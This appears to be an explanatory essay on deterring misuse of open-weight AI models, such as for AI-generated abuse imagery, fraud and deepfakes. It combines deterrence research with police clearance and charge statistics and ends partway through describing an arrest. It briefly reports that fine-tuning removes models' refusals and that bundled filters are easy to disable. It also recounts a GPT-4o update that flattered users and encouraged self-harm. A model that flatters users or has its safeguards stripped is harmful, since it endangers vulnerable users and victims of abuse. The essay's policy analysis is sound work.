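# Deterring misuse of open-weight AI models when few offenders can be identified

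## Why is misuse of a downloaded model hard to trace?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model can be used only through a service that its provider controls, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. People have used both kinds to commit crimes, but misuse of a closed model is easier to trace because it happens on a company's computers, usually under an account, and the company can check its records. Someone can misuse an open-weight model on a private computer without the developer ever learning of it.

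Misuse that is hard to trace is a problem for criminal law, which discourages crime largely by threatening to punish offenders (here, people who use a model to commit a crime or cause serious harm). The threat works only if the police can find them. Governments, developers and child-protection groups have therefore considered other measures, including hidden marks in a model's output, identity checks, legal liability for companies, pressure on websites and payment firms, and precautions before release. How much these measures can achieve depends partly on what a downloaded model is and on where an offender using one would otherwise have left a trace.

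### What a download contains

A model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer's software runs large quantities of text or images through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Anyone who has the file of weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without further permission from the developer or any connection to the developer.

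Newspapers often call open-weight models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, reserve "fully open" for releases that also include the training data and training pipeline. The distinction matters little for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run or alter a model. Hardware matters more. Many image generators and smaller text models run on a home computer, but the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that open models are six to twelve months behind the best closed ones.

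A downloader can also change the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific set of examples to adjust its output. This takes far less data and computing power than the original training. The technique used to adapt a model to legal documents can also remove its trained refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

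Developers nevertheless have good reasons to release weights. Tse and colleagues group the benefits under transparency, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over the technology. A hospital can run a model on its own premises and keep its patient records there. Speakers of a language that commercial developers neglect can fine-tune a model for it, and security teams can adapt one to look for flaws in their own systems. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent researchers to study the safety of a near-frontier system. But Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that some research also requires the training data, which most developers of open models do not publish.

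Kapoor and colleagues also set out a framework for assessing an open model's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what closed models and older technologies already make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, recorded high-level consensus that this is the right comparison. Marginal risk is hard to measure because the privacy that makes an open model useful to the hospital also conceals the evidence of misuse needed to measure it.

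### The main misuses

Misuse of open models is best documented for AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, monitors the forums where offenders exchange images and advice. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice", because they run locally and place no restrictions on what a user asks for. Rebecca Portnoff, a child-safety expert quoted from a Bloomberg investigation in Tangermann's *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI* (2026), puts the number of open models used for this purpose at more than 500, up from fewer than a dozen two years earlier.

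The amount of material is also rising, though the counts need careful reading. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the news site bdnews24 in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). But 2025 was a low year for still images. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* gives a combined total of 15,036 images and videos for 2024 and 2025, of which 8,029 date from 2025. The other 7,000 or so date from 2024, and only 13 of those were videos. In 2025 the number of videos rose to 3,443, while the number of still images fell. Several open video models came out that year, and the IWF's analysts believe some offenders moved from stills to video. The IWF also cautions that its totals depend on where its analysts look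 and what the public reports.

Intimate-image abuse means making or sharing sexual images of a real person without consent, including AI-generated ones. In the first six months of 2026, children in the United Kingdom made 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some offenders use "nudify" apps, which produce the image on request, rather than running a model at home, and the app's operator may have customer records.

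Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the use of AI-generated content in scams, fraud and blackmail is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe this is remains limited. On cybercrime, they cite security analyses by AI companies, which indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in their operations. Companies can see such activity on their own services but have no comparable view of what attackers do with downloaded models, so this evidence probably understates open models' role.

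Concern about AI help with weapons so far rests more on what models could do than on recorded crimes. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If open-weight models trail these by a year or less, people may soon be able to download models with similar abilities, and no company can enforce such safeguards on a downloaded model.

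### One request by two routes

Suppose someone wants to use a closed model to write messages impersonating a bank. They must usually open an account, which requires at least an email address or phone number, and some providers ask for proof of identity. A paid plan adds a payment record. Filters, which are programs separate from the model, then screen the user's requests and the model's responses. The provider can log each exchange along with the account and network address it came from, and can ban the user if monitoring reveals a pattern of fraud. If a victim later complains, the police can ask for the provider's records, with whatever legal authority their country requires.

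All of these controls can fail. An offender can register under a false name, and filters miss some misuse. Tangermann reports that people have continued to produce child sexual abuse imagery with closed models from Elon Musk's xAI. Even so, most of the steps leave some information with a company that the police can approach.

Who can see the requests sent to an open-weight model depends on where the user runs it. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish a user's own machine from computers rented from a general cloud service or a company that specialises in hosting models. The developer does not see the requests by default in any of these cases.

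| Point of control | Open-weight model on a rented computer | Open-weight model on a home computer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | With the cloud or hosting company, not the developer | None |
| Payment | To the cloud or hosting company | None for using the model |
| Filter | Depends on the company and the user | Only if the user chooses to keep one |
| Log | The company may keep one | Only what remains on the user's own machine |
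| Ban | The company can close the account, but the user keeps the weights | Nobody can impose one |
| Police request | Goes to the cloud or hosting company | No company holds a record of use |

Some developers publish filters with the weights. These filters help users who want to build a safe product, but Casper and colleagues describe them as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

With a closed model, the police can start from a fraudulent message and, if they can connect it to the service, use the provider's log to find an account and perhaps a name. If the model runs on a home computer, the only record of the request is on that computer, so the police need a suspect before they can search it. Download records are weak evidence because so many people download these models, presumably almost all for lawful purposes. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight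 model from OpenAI, at over 3 million a month from the hosting site Hugging Face alone. Users can also pass copies directly to one another.

Some evidence suggests that offenders understand this difference and act on it. IWF analysts have seen members of dark-web forums (sites reached through anonymity software) advise one another against using cloud-based models to make abuse imagery. Some forums ban users who try them. Members cite surveillance, data retention and the risk that someone could link the activity to an individual. But these communities prize anonymity, so their caution is weak evidence of how a teenager who finds a nudify app through an advertisement would behave.

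A provider that discovers a problem with a closed model can withdraw it. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. A developer can still slow the spread by stopping further downloads, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out, but cannot make anyone install a safer version.

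### Four events that are often run together

Discussions of "detecting AI misuse" tend to merge four separate steps: noticing that harm has occurred, establishing that the offender used AI, working out which model it was, and identifying the offender. Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next, and a tool that helps with one may not help with the others.

Harm can go unnoticed for a long time, or permanently. Fraud victims usually find out that they have lost money, but a person whose photograph an offender has altered and kept on a private disk may never know. The IWF says that its figures understate the scale of AI-generated abuse material because it cannot see the substantial proportion held on offline devices and in encrypted networks.

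As AI output has improved, it has become harder to establish that AI was used to make an image. *'Infinite violations'* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that IWF researchers label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes or if the victim says it is artificial. In some cases the analysts can tell only because they recognise the child and know that the scene never took place. The 420 reports from British children may also include images that someone faked with ordinary editing software.

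Even when investigators can tell that AI was used, they may not be able to tell which model. An image file sometimes carries data about the software that produced it, but the IWF finds that this information is often missing. Open-weight models also change as different people, often in different countries, fine-tune, modify and redistribute them, so knowing the name of the original model may reveal little about the version that caused the harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists tools for tracing the origin of harmful models among its research priorities.

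Closed and open-weight models differ most at the last event, identifying the person. Investigators who learn that an image came from a closed model can ask the company behind it, which may have a log. If the image came from an open-weight model, they know only which file was used, and a very large number of people have that file. For this reason, Tse and colleagues count the inability to attribute particular instances of misuse to a source among the risks of open release.

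The police may still identify an offender before they know which model the offender used, or whether there was a model at all. An offender who makes an image at home may send it from a personal account, sell it for money that can be traced, or leave it on a device that the police seize for another reason. Portnoff's remark that running a model privately gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety" is consistent with this, since they may be less safe than they think.

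## Why does the chance of being caught matter more than the punishment?

Offenders who run a model at home because they feel safe there believe they are unlikely to be caught. Research on deterrence, the prevention of crime by the threat of punishment, suggests that people's perceived chance of being caught usually influences them more than the length of the sentence. More than 250 years ago, the Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria wrote that what restrains crime is "not the cruelty of punishments, but their infallibility", and that even a moderate punishment makes a strong impression if it is certain.

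In *Deterrence*, a review of modern evidence, Nagin names Beccaria and the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham as the founders of the theory. Theorists have since described the threat of punishment in terms of certainty (the probability that a crime leads to legal punishment), severity (how heavy the punishment is) and immediacy (how soon it follows the crime). Researchers have studied immediacy least, partly because it is hard to measure. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, ranks immediacy behind certainty but ahead of severity. Nagin doubts that faster punishment must deter more, even in theory, since an offender would rather pay a fine late but may want to get a prison term over with.

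### Becker's decision rule

In 1968 the American economist Gary Becker put deterrence theory into mathematical form by treating crime as a choice, in which a person compares costs with benefits. Durlauf and Nagin (2009), in *The Deterrent Effect of Imprisonment*, give a simple version that reduces to a single line. Suppose a crime brings a gain G and takes effort E, and that punishment would feel like a loss of S. If p is the probability of punishment, the offender ends up with G − E − S with probability p, and with G − E otherwise. The average of the two is G − E − (p × S). Someone who refrains gets nothing, so a person offends if

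G − E > p × S

Here p is the perceived risk of being caught, which may differ from the true risk. S is how bad the punishment feels to the offender, so it may differ between two people who face the same sentence. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2018), in *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, estimated S for individual bank robbers. Each extra minute inside the bank brings a robber more money but a higher risk of arrest, so when a robber leaves suggests how much that robber minds prison. They found that more skilled robbers minded it more.

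The rule alone gives no reason to prefer certainty to severity. A 10 percent chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected cost of $1,000, and doubling either p or S doubles that cost. Becker's advice to governments was close to the opposite of Beccaria's. Police are expensive, so a government can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily. If that worked for open-weight models, legislators could make up for poor detection with severe penalties.

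### The optimal fine and the limit of wealth

The simplest way to make up for a low chance of punishment is to raise the fine. Economists in Becker's tradition set the optimal fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment (h / p). If a fraud does $10,000 of harm and half of all such offenders have to pay, the fine is $20,000. Offenders then pay $10,000 on average, which equals the harm, so they come out ahead only if they gain more than that from the crime. The fine rises to $100,000 if one offender in ten pays, and to $10 million if one in a thousand does.

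Hardly any offender has $10 million, and a court cannot collect more than the offender owns. If an offender has $20,000 and the chance of being caught, p, is one in a thousand, the expected fine is at most $20. Raising the legal maximum from $1 million to $10 million does not change that. For the formula to work again, p would have to rise to at least one half, which is the $10,000 harm divided by the offender's $20,000. The formula still works for very small harms (a $5 harm calls for a $5,000 fine), but governments are worried about larger ones.

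### A worked example with prison

The threat of prison can deter even people who have no money to pay a fine. But people tend to give less weight to consequences further in the future, so the later years of a long sentence tend to deter them less than the early years.

Suppose a crime gains the offender $300 after accounting for effort. The first year in prison feels like a loss of $60,000, and each later year counts 0.8 times as much as the one before (a discount factor of 0.8), so the second feels like a loss of $48,000 and the third $38,400. The table applies these numbers to two prison sentences and two chances of being caught.

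| Perceived risk (p) | Sentence | Felt cost of the sentence (S) | Expected cost (p × S) | Does it deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 years | about $201,700 | about $202 | No |
| 0.001 | 10 years | about $267,800 | about $268 | No |
| 0.002 | 5 years | about $201,700 | about $403 | Yes |

Doubling the sentence adds only $66 to the expected cost, because someone deciding today gives little weight to years six to ten. Doubling p adds $202, because it multiplies the whole punishment, including the first year. In this example, no sentence is long enough to deter at a risk of one in a thousand. As the sentence gets longer, its felt cost approaches $300,000 but never reaches it, so the expected cost stays below the $300 gain.

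Real offenders may be even less patient. *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (2016) estimates an average annual discount factor of 0.74, using differences in sentence length created by a mass pardon in Italy. The factor varies by age, education, nationality and type of crime. With 0.74 in place of 0.8, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being caught gives an expected cost of about $180 for a five-year sentence and $219 for a ten-year sentence.

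### Other reasons why certainty weighs more

Whether the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment can depend on an offender's attitude to risk. A 10 percent chance of one year in prison and a 1 percent chance of ten years both average a tenth of a year. Cautious people may fear the ten-year sentence more, and Becker's case for rare but heavy punishment assumes offenders of this kind. People who enjoy a gamble prefer the 99 percent chance of getting away with it. Even cautious people may fear the longer sentence less if they discount its later years. On the figures above, discounting leaves the 1 percent chance of ten years with an expected cost of about $2,700, compared with $6,000 for the 10 percent chance of one year.

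Nagin points out that a person who is arrested can lose friends, family ties, work and reputation whatever the court later decides, and that these losses may far outweigh the formal punishment. If they add $20,000 to the example, doubling p now adds $222 to the expected cost of the five-year sentence, while doubling the sentence still adds only $66.

Potential offenders may also not know what the punishment is. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, gives this as one reason harsher penalties have little effect. Harsher penalties can even make punishment less likely. *Criminal Deterrence Research at the Outset of the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 1998) reports that attempts to deter drunk driving with harsher penalties commonly failed because judges or juries thought the penalties excessive and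 refused to convict guilty drivers.

Very small risks are harder to assess. A person may treat one chance in a thousand as zero, and then p × S is zero whatever the sentence. Yet Durlauf and Nagin cite considerable experimental evidence that many people overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones. If so, a modest rise in a very low true risk could produce a much larger rise in perceived risk. Durlauf and Nagin knew of no research that tested this on people who were close to committing a crime.

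### What happens when sentences get longer

It is hard to measure how sentences affect crime, because crime also affects sentences. A crime wave may lead politicians to toughen the law, or overload the courts so that fewer offenders go to prison. Prison also prevents crime by keeping offenders off the streets (incapacitation), and crime statistics alone do not separate this effect from deterrence. Nagin therefore relies on five studies whose designs come closer to isolating deterrence.

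In a randomised trial, Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski compared ways of getting people to pay court-imposed fines. The imminent threat of even a short time in jail proved a powerful incentive to pay, an effect they called "the miracle of the cells". People who failed to pay were very likely to be jailed. The trial dealt with unpaid fines, though, not new crimes.

Helland and Tabarrok studied California's three-strikes law, which set a minimum of 25 years in prison for a third serious or violent felony, or "strike". They compared people with two strikes to people with one who had been tried for a second but convicted of an offence that did not count. The two groups were similar in age, race and time in prison. Those with two strikes had about 20 percent fewer arrests afterwards. Durlauf and Nagin find the study convincing but caution that people who escaped a second strike may have had better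 lawyers. Even if deterrence explains the whole difference, the cost of imprisoning someone for 25 years or more probably far exceeded the benefit.

Project Exile, in Richmond, Virginia, sent gun cases against people with felony records to federal court, where convictions carried far longer sentences than under state law. Raphael and Ludwig compared adult and juvenile homicide arrests in Richmond, and compared the city's gun homicides with those in cities with similar earlier trends. They found no apparent deterrent effect.

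Punishment also becomes more likely and more severe on the day a young person passes from the juvenile to the adult courts. Lee and McCrary looked for a sudden fall in offending at 18 in individual crime histories from Florida, and found one too small to distinguish statistically from zero. In an early version of their paper, *Crime, Punishment, and Myopia*, they inferred that potential offenders are extremely impatient, short-sighted or both. Hjalmarsson used a national survey of young people's self-reported behaviour and expectations. Young men raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

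Nagin reads the five studies as evidence of diminishing returns. Some punishment deters, and lengthening a short sentence may deter further, but adding years to an already long one has little or no effect. This is compatible with his 1998 review, in which he accepts that the justice system as a whole prevents a great deal of crime. He notes there that governments usually have to decide whether to add something to the system, and that its overall effect doesn't show how much an addition would achieve.

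Research on people who have already been punished also suggests that the chance of being caught matters more than the punishment. *Studying Deterrence Among High-Risk Adolescents* (Loughran, Brame and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that followed 1,354 serious young offenders in Philadelphia and Phoenix for seven years. Those sent to institutions averaged 1.2 new arrests a year, against 0.63 for those on probation. But judges tend to send the highest-risk offenders to institutions, and the difference essentially disappeared when the researchers compared young people with similar backgrounds. Longer stays did not reduce reoffending either. A stronger belief that arrest was likely was associated with less reoffending.

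### Police who stand guard and police who investigate

The evidence that a higher chance of being caught deters crime comes mainly from studies of policing. Most estimates that Durlauf and Nagin review imply that 10 percent more police presence reduces total crime by about 3 percent. The more persuasive estimates use changes in policing that had nothing to do with local crime. For example, when the US government raised its terrorism alert level in 2002 and 2003, the city of Washington put more officers around the National Mall, and crime there fell. In a randomised experiment in Minneapolis, Sherman and Weisburd roughly doubled patrols at some of the places with the most crime and left others unchanged. Calls to the police about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent.

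These studies concern the police, so Nagin concludes, more narrowly than Beccaria did, that the certainty of apprehension is what deters. Punishment also depends on the probabilities of prosecution, conviction and sentence, but nearly all the evidence for certainty concerns arrest. NIJ adds that there is no evidence of a stronger deterrent effect when conviction or imprisonment becomes more likely, though Durlauf and Nagin found little research on those later stages. The young men Hjalmarsson studied expected jail to be more likely and did not change their behaviour, which fits Nagin's conclusion.

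Nagin also distinguishes two ways police affect the risk of apprehension. Officers act as "sentinels" when their presence prevents a crime, as when a police car outside a liquor store deters a would-be robber because capture would be almost certain. They act as "apprehension agents" when they catch someone after a crime. Nagin considers the sentinel role the main source of deterrence, and there is limited evidence that catching offenders afterwards deters others. Faster responses to emergency calls did not lead to more arrests, perhaps because most people call long after the offender has left, and Nagin doubts that better investigation raises the risk of capture much.

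There is good evidence that more policing reduces crime, but it comes largely from patrols, and police cannot patrol a private computer. Although they can watch forums and marketplaces, when someone misuses an open-weight model at home to generate an image or a fraudulent message, their role is mainly to find that person afterward.

### Is certainty enough without severity?

In *Putting Severity of Punishment Back in the Deterrence Package*, Mendes and McDonald object that the certainty of being caught deters no one if no punishment follows. They argue that the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction and the length of the sentence multiply. If police arrest 40 percent of offenders, courts convict half of those, and the average sentence is ten years, an offender can expect two years in prison per crime (0.4 × 0.5 × 10). If any of the three is zero, so is the expected punishment. They contend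 that many researchers missed the effect of severity because their statistical models added the three parts as if each worked alone.

One paper reviewed 39 analyses from 33 published studies. Models that added the chance of punishment to its severity almost never found an effect of severity, while 15 of the 24 that multiplied them did. The paper also reanalysed 1970 data from about 30 US states. Multiplying the chance of prison by the length of the sentence gave an expected punishment of 1.8 months for a robbery, about six days for a burglary and three for a theft. In the models that multiplied the two, severity had an effect on robbery and burglary, but its effect on theft was less consistent.

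Mendes and McDonald's logic is sound, but the data only weakly support longer sentences. A comparison of states in a single year cannot show whether punishment reduced crime or crime changed punishment. Nagin finds the same fault in the early studies generally. He does not claim, however, that severity can be zero. The fine-payment trial shows that a certain consequence must be unpleasant, though it need not be harsh. Mendes and McDonald also insist on multiplying certainty by severity, which weakens the case for longer sentences when police rarely solve a crime. If the chance of arrest is close to zero, so is the expected punishment, and a longer sentence adds little to it.

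### Is there a threshold below which certainty has no effect?

Becker's rule implies that any increase in perceived risk deters at least the people who were close to refraining anyway, but Tittle and Rowe proposed in 1974 that the certainty of arrest has no noticeable effect until it reaches a critical level. They compared Florida's cities and counties in 1971 by clearance rate, the share of reported crimes that police resolve with an arrest. *Certainty of Arrest and Crime Rates for Major Felonies* (Bailey, 1976) gives their figures. Across all counties, the correlation between clearance and crime was −0.65, so counties with higher clearance rates tended to have much less crime. The correlation was only −0.13 among counties that cleared less than 30 percent of crimes, and slightly positive among cities below that level. Counties below 30 percent had a median of 32.5 felonies per 1,000 people,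 compared with 11.7 for those above it.

Bailey objected that Tittle and Rowe had used only one state and one year, and had combined all felonies. Bailey repeated the analysis for 1972 with each crime separate and found no common threshold. Burglary rates began to fall once arrests passed 25 percent of reported offences, larceny and car theft only after 50 percent, and robbery in cities after 75 percent. Murder and rape followed no consistent pattern.

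A deeper problem with both analyses is that the number of recorded crimes enters both the crime rate and the arrest rate. If the police in one town record more of the crimes that occur, its crime rate rises and its arrest rate falls, even if offenders there behave as they do elsewhere. Durlauf and Nagin note that such errors can create the appearance of deterrence. Later tests had mixed results. *Deterrence and the tipping effect*, on cities and counties in Virginia, reports a single threshold at a relatively low level of certainty. Greenberg, Kessler and Logan (1979) followed US cities from 1964 to 1970 and found no meaningful relationship between arrest rates and crime rates at any level. *Crime and Arrests*, which covers two Oklahoma cities from 1967 to 1980, reports that arrests reduced robbery but not burglary, larceny or car theft.

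Better support for a threshold comes from a study of individuals. In *Re-Examining the Functional Form of the Certainty Effect in Deterrence Theory*, Loughran, Pogarsky and colleagues (2012) compared what serious young offenders believed about their chance of punishment with the crimes they admitted to. They let the data determine the shape of the relationship instead of assuming a straight line. Perceived risk made no difference until it reached between 0.3 and 0.4, and its effect grew much stronger near the top of the scale. Using self-reports avoids the problem with recorded crime, but the study covered only young people who had already committed serious offences, and people with more to lose might respond to a smaller risk.

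### Risks close to zero

None of this evidence covers risks as low as one in a thousand. Bailey's lowest band ran from zero to 10 percent, and even theft, the least-solved crime in the data Mendes and McDonald used, had an average clearance rate of 12 percent. Applying these results to a risk a hundred times smaller is guesswork, although studies of people who feel anonymous online are closer to this situation.

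The guess depends on which account is right. If deterrence requires a risk of being caught anywhere near 30 percent, raising the risk from one in a thousand to two in a thousand deters no one. If Becker's rule holds even at very low risks, the same change deters only people who were already close to being deterred. It worked in the example because the gain was $300. If the gain had been $1,000, the five-year sentence would have deterred only once the risk reached about one in 200.

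When the chance of being caught is this low, potential victims may still have some protection because people misjudge the risk. Durlauf and Nagin report that most people overestimate their chance of punishment, so a beginner may hesitate even where the true risk is negligible. This is consistent with the threshold that Loughran and colleagues found, because a person can overestimate a tiny risk many times over and still put it well below 30 percent. The protection may not last, because people revise their estimates when they offend and nothing happens. Nagin's 1998 review describes police crackdowns whose effect began to fade while they were still under way, as potential offenders learned by trial and error that they had overestimated the danger. Someone who generates illegal images at home every night has many chances to discover that the risk is low.

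In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force, and the risk of arrest collapsed across the country. According to the Norwegian legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, whose account Nagin cites, robbery and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud was less affected. This is a single, unusual case, but it suggests that the threat of arrest had been holding back street crime far more than fraud, which depends less on whether an officer is in sight. Misuse of a model on a private computer is closer to fraud in that respect.

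## How are offenders found, and how often?

The one-in-a-thousand risk in the examples above was an assumption. The real chance of catching someone who misuses an open-weight model is unknown, because police statistics classify crimes by legal offence and rarely record which software an offender used. Figures exist for broader categories that include some of this misuse, such as intimate-image abuse and cybercrime, and court records describe how police found particular people.

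A conviction depends on a chain of events. Someone has to report the crime, the police have to investigate it and identify a suspect, a prosecutor has to bring a charge, and a court has to convict. If each probability assumes that the previous step has happened, the overall chance is their product:

P(conviction) = P(reported) × P(investigated) × P(identified) × P(charged) × P(convicted)

Even if each of the five probabilities were one half, only about 3 percent of crimes would lead to a conviction. Figures from hotlines such as the Internet Watch Foundation describe the start of this chain. They count images or reports, and a report may never lead the police to a person.

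### Intimate-image abuse in England and Wales

The most detailed figures come from Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity. It asked all 43 police forces in England and Wales for their records, and 25 supplied usable outcomes. *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, by Fflur Jones, reports that between July 2021 and February 2026 these forces recorded 21,905 offences, of which 1,047 led to a charge or court summons. In another 12,265, the police identified a suspect but nobody was charged.

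The police therefore identified a suspect in at least 13,312 cases, or 60.8 percent. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some of the remaining cases were still open. Of the cases with an identified suspect, 7.9 percent led to a charge, which is 4.8 percent of all recorded offences (0.608 × 0.079), or about one in 21.

Most of these cases failed after the police had a suspect. In 6,848 of the 12,265 uncharged cases, the victim withdrew or could not support the investigation. In the other 5,417, the victim supported it but the evidence was insufficient. Refuge's caseworkers describe officers who blamed victims for having shared a picture, and victims who feared retaliation. Many victims do not have a copy of the images, and the police can be slow to seize the suspect's device. An invitation to a voluntary interview gives a suspect time to delete files. These accounts come from women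 who sought Refuge's help, so they cannot show how often each problem occurs.

Recorded offences rose by 27 percent between the year to June 2022 and the year to June 2025, but the number of charges barely changed, from 236 to 233. The charge rate fell from 5.8 to 4.5 percent. Part of the rise may reflect changes in the law and in how police record offences. Across England and Wales, police recorded about 13,000 offences under two new categories in the year to March 2025, according to End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image-based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025). The categories are sharing or threatening to share intimate images, and cyberflashing (sending someone unwanted sexual images).

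Refuge's figures do not show how many victims knew about the images and went to the police. If half of all offences reached the police, the chance of identifying a suspect would fall from 61 percent to about 30 percent, and the chance of a charge to 2.4 percent. If one in ten did, the chances would be 6 percent and 0.5 percent. Low reporting matters if Loughran and colleagues are right that perceived risk has no deterrent effect below a threshold of 30 to 40 percent. The police identify suspects in recorded cases more often than that, but low reporting could easily push the overall risk below the threshold.

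Jones also gives no conviction figures, and notes only that since threatening to share an image became a crime in 2021, Refuge's technology team has not supported any victim whose offender was convicted of it.

The figures also combine real photographs with AI-generated ones. In the written answer *Intimate Image Abuse*, Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2026) told Parliament that official statistics count threats to share intimate images, but she could not say how many involved deepfakes. Greater Manchester Police (2026), asked about images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, searched six weeks of sexual offence records for the keyword "AI" and found no case that mentioned Grok or the social network X. That search could find only cases in which an officer had typed "AI". A former partner who posts a real photograph is probably easier to identify than a stranger who generates a fake one, so the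 61 percent figure is likely too high for anonymous offenders who use AI.

### Cybercrime and fraud

The chance of a charge is much lower for cybercrime. Victims of hacking and fraud in England and Wales reported to a national centre, Action Fraud, and a police bureau sent local forces only the cases with a viable lead. The table uses figures for the year to March 2025 from the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. "Computer misuse" covers hacking and related offences.

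| Link in the chain | Intimate-image abuse (25 forces, 2021–26) | Computer misuse (year to March 2025) | Fraud (year to March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offences reported | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Recorded offences | 21,905 | 55,576 | 1,225,778 |
| Referred to a local force | Does not apply | 2,202 (4.0%) | 50,715 (4.1%) |
| Suspect identified | At least 13,312 (60.8%) | Not given for these cases | Not given for these cases |
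| Charged or summonsed | 1,047 | 61 | 5,530 |
| Charges per recorded offence | 1 in 21 | 1 in about 900 | 1 in about 220 |
| Convicted | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

For computer misuse, multiplying the two rates gives 0.040 × 0.028, or about 0.0011. This is close to the one-in-a-thousand risk assumed earlier, even before accounting for crimes that victims never reported.

This is a rough estimate because the Home Office cannot link fraud and computer misuse charges to individual reports, so a charge in one year may concern a crime from an earlier one. The year before, police brought 147 charges for 40,832 recorded computer misuse offences, or about one for every 280, so the rate can change threefold in a year. Other agencies sometimes lead these investigations and may not report the results. There are no newer figures yet because the Home Office left fraud and computer misuse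 out of its next bulletin while the police moved to a new reporting system.

An offender's risk of being charged also depends on how often they offend. If each of 150 recorded frauds had an independent one-in-220 chance of leading to a charge, the person who committed them would have about an even chance of being charged at least once. But these chances are not independent, since someone who hides well once will probably do so again. Police may also link hundreds of reports to a single suspect, so one arrest can resolve many crimes.

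Cybercrime investigations tend to fail earlier than those into intimate-image abuse. Police closed 4,667 computer misuse cases in the year to March 2025, 3,190 of them (68 percent) without identifying a suspect.

### When the victim knows the offender

Much of this difference probably depends on whether the victim can name someone. According to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026), police closed 1.8 percent of violent crimes involving domestic abuse without identifying a suspect, compared with 19.5 percent of other violent crimes. The charge rates were much closer, at 7.3 and 5.7 percent in the year to March 2025. Victims of domestic abuse are more likely to withdraw their support for a case, which offsets much of the advantage of knowing who did it.

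No comparable figures exist for AI-generated images, but many known cases involve acquaintances. Matthew Faranda-Diedrich, an American lawyer, says in Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) that both the victims and the offenders were aged 14 to 16 in most of the deepfake cases he has handled.

In 2024, the discovery of Telegram chat rooms where members shared deepfakes of people they knew led to a national crackdown in South Korea. The Korea Herald reports that police solved 3,411 of the 4,413 online sex crimes reported between November 2024 and October 2025, and booked 3,557 suspects. Deepfakes accounted for 1,553 of the reported cases, and 62 percent of the deepfake suspects were teenagers. According to Financial News (2025), the share of all reported online sex crimes that police solved rose from 69.5 percent to 77.3 percent in a year.

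The arrest rate for deepfakes alone may be lower. NPR's *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (2024) reports that it was 48 percent in 2023, well below the rate for other digital sex crimes. NPR also cites an analysis by the broadcaster MBC, which found that about half of the offenders tried received suspended sentences. Even 48 percent is hundreds of times the charge rate for computer misuse in England and Wales, though an arrest comes before a charge. When someone makes a deepfake of a classmate, police have only a few people to question, whatever software the offender used.

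### The trails that led to offenders

Steven Anderegg's case most closely matches the problem of a model that runs privately. Prosecutors say that Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, on a personal laptop, added components that enabled it to depict genitals, and used it to make sexual images of young children. None of this alerted anyone, but in October 2023 Instagram's parent company, Meta, reported that an account had sent such images to a minor in a direct message. American companies send these reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them to the police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors* says that the recipient was a 15-year-old boy and that Anderegg had explained to him how the software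 worked. Police linked the account to Anderegg and then searched the laptop.

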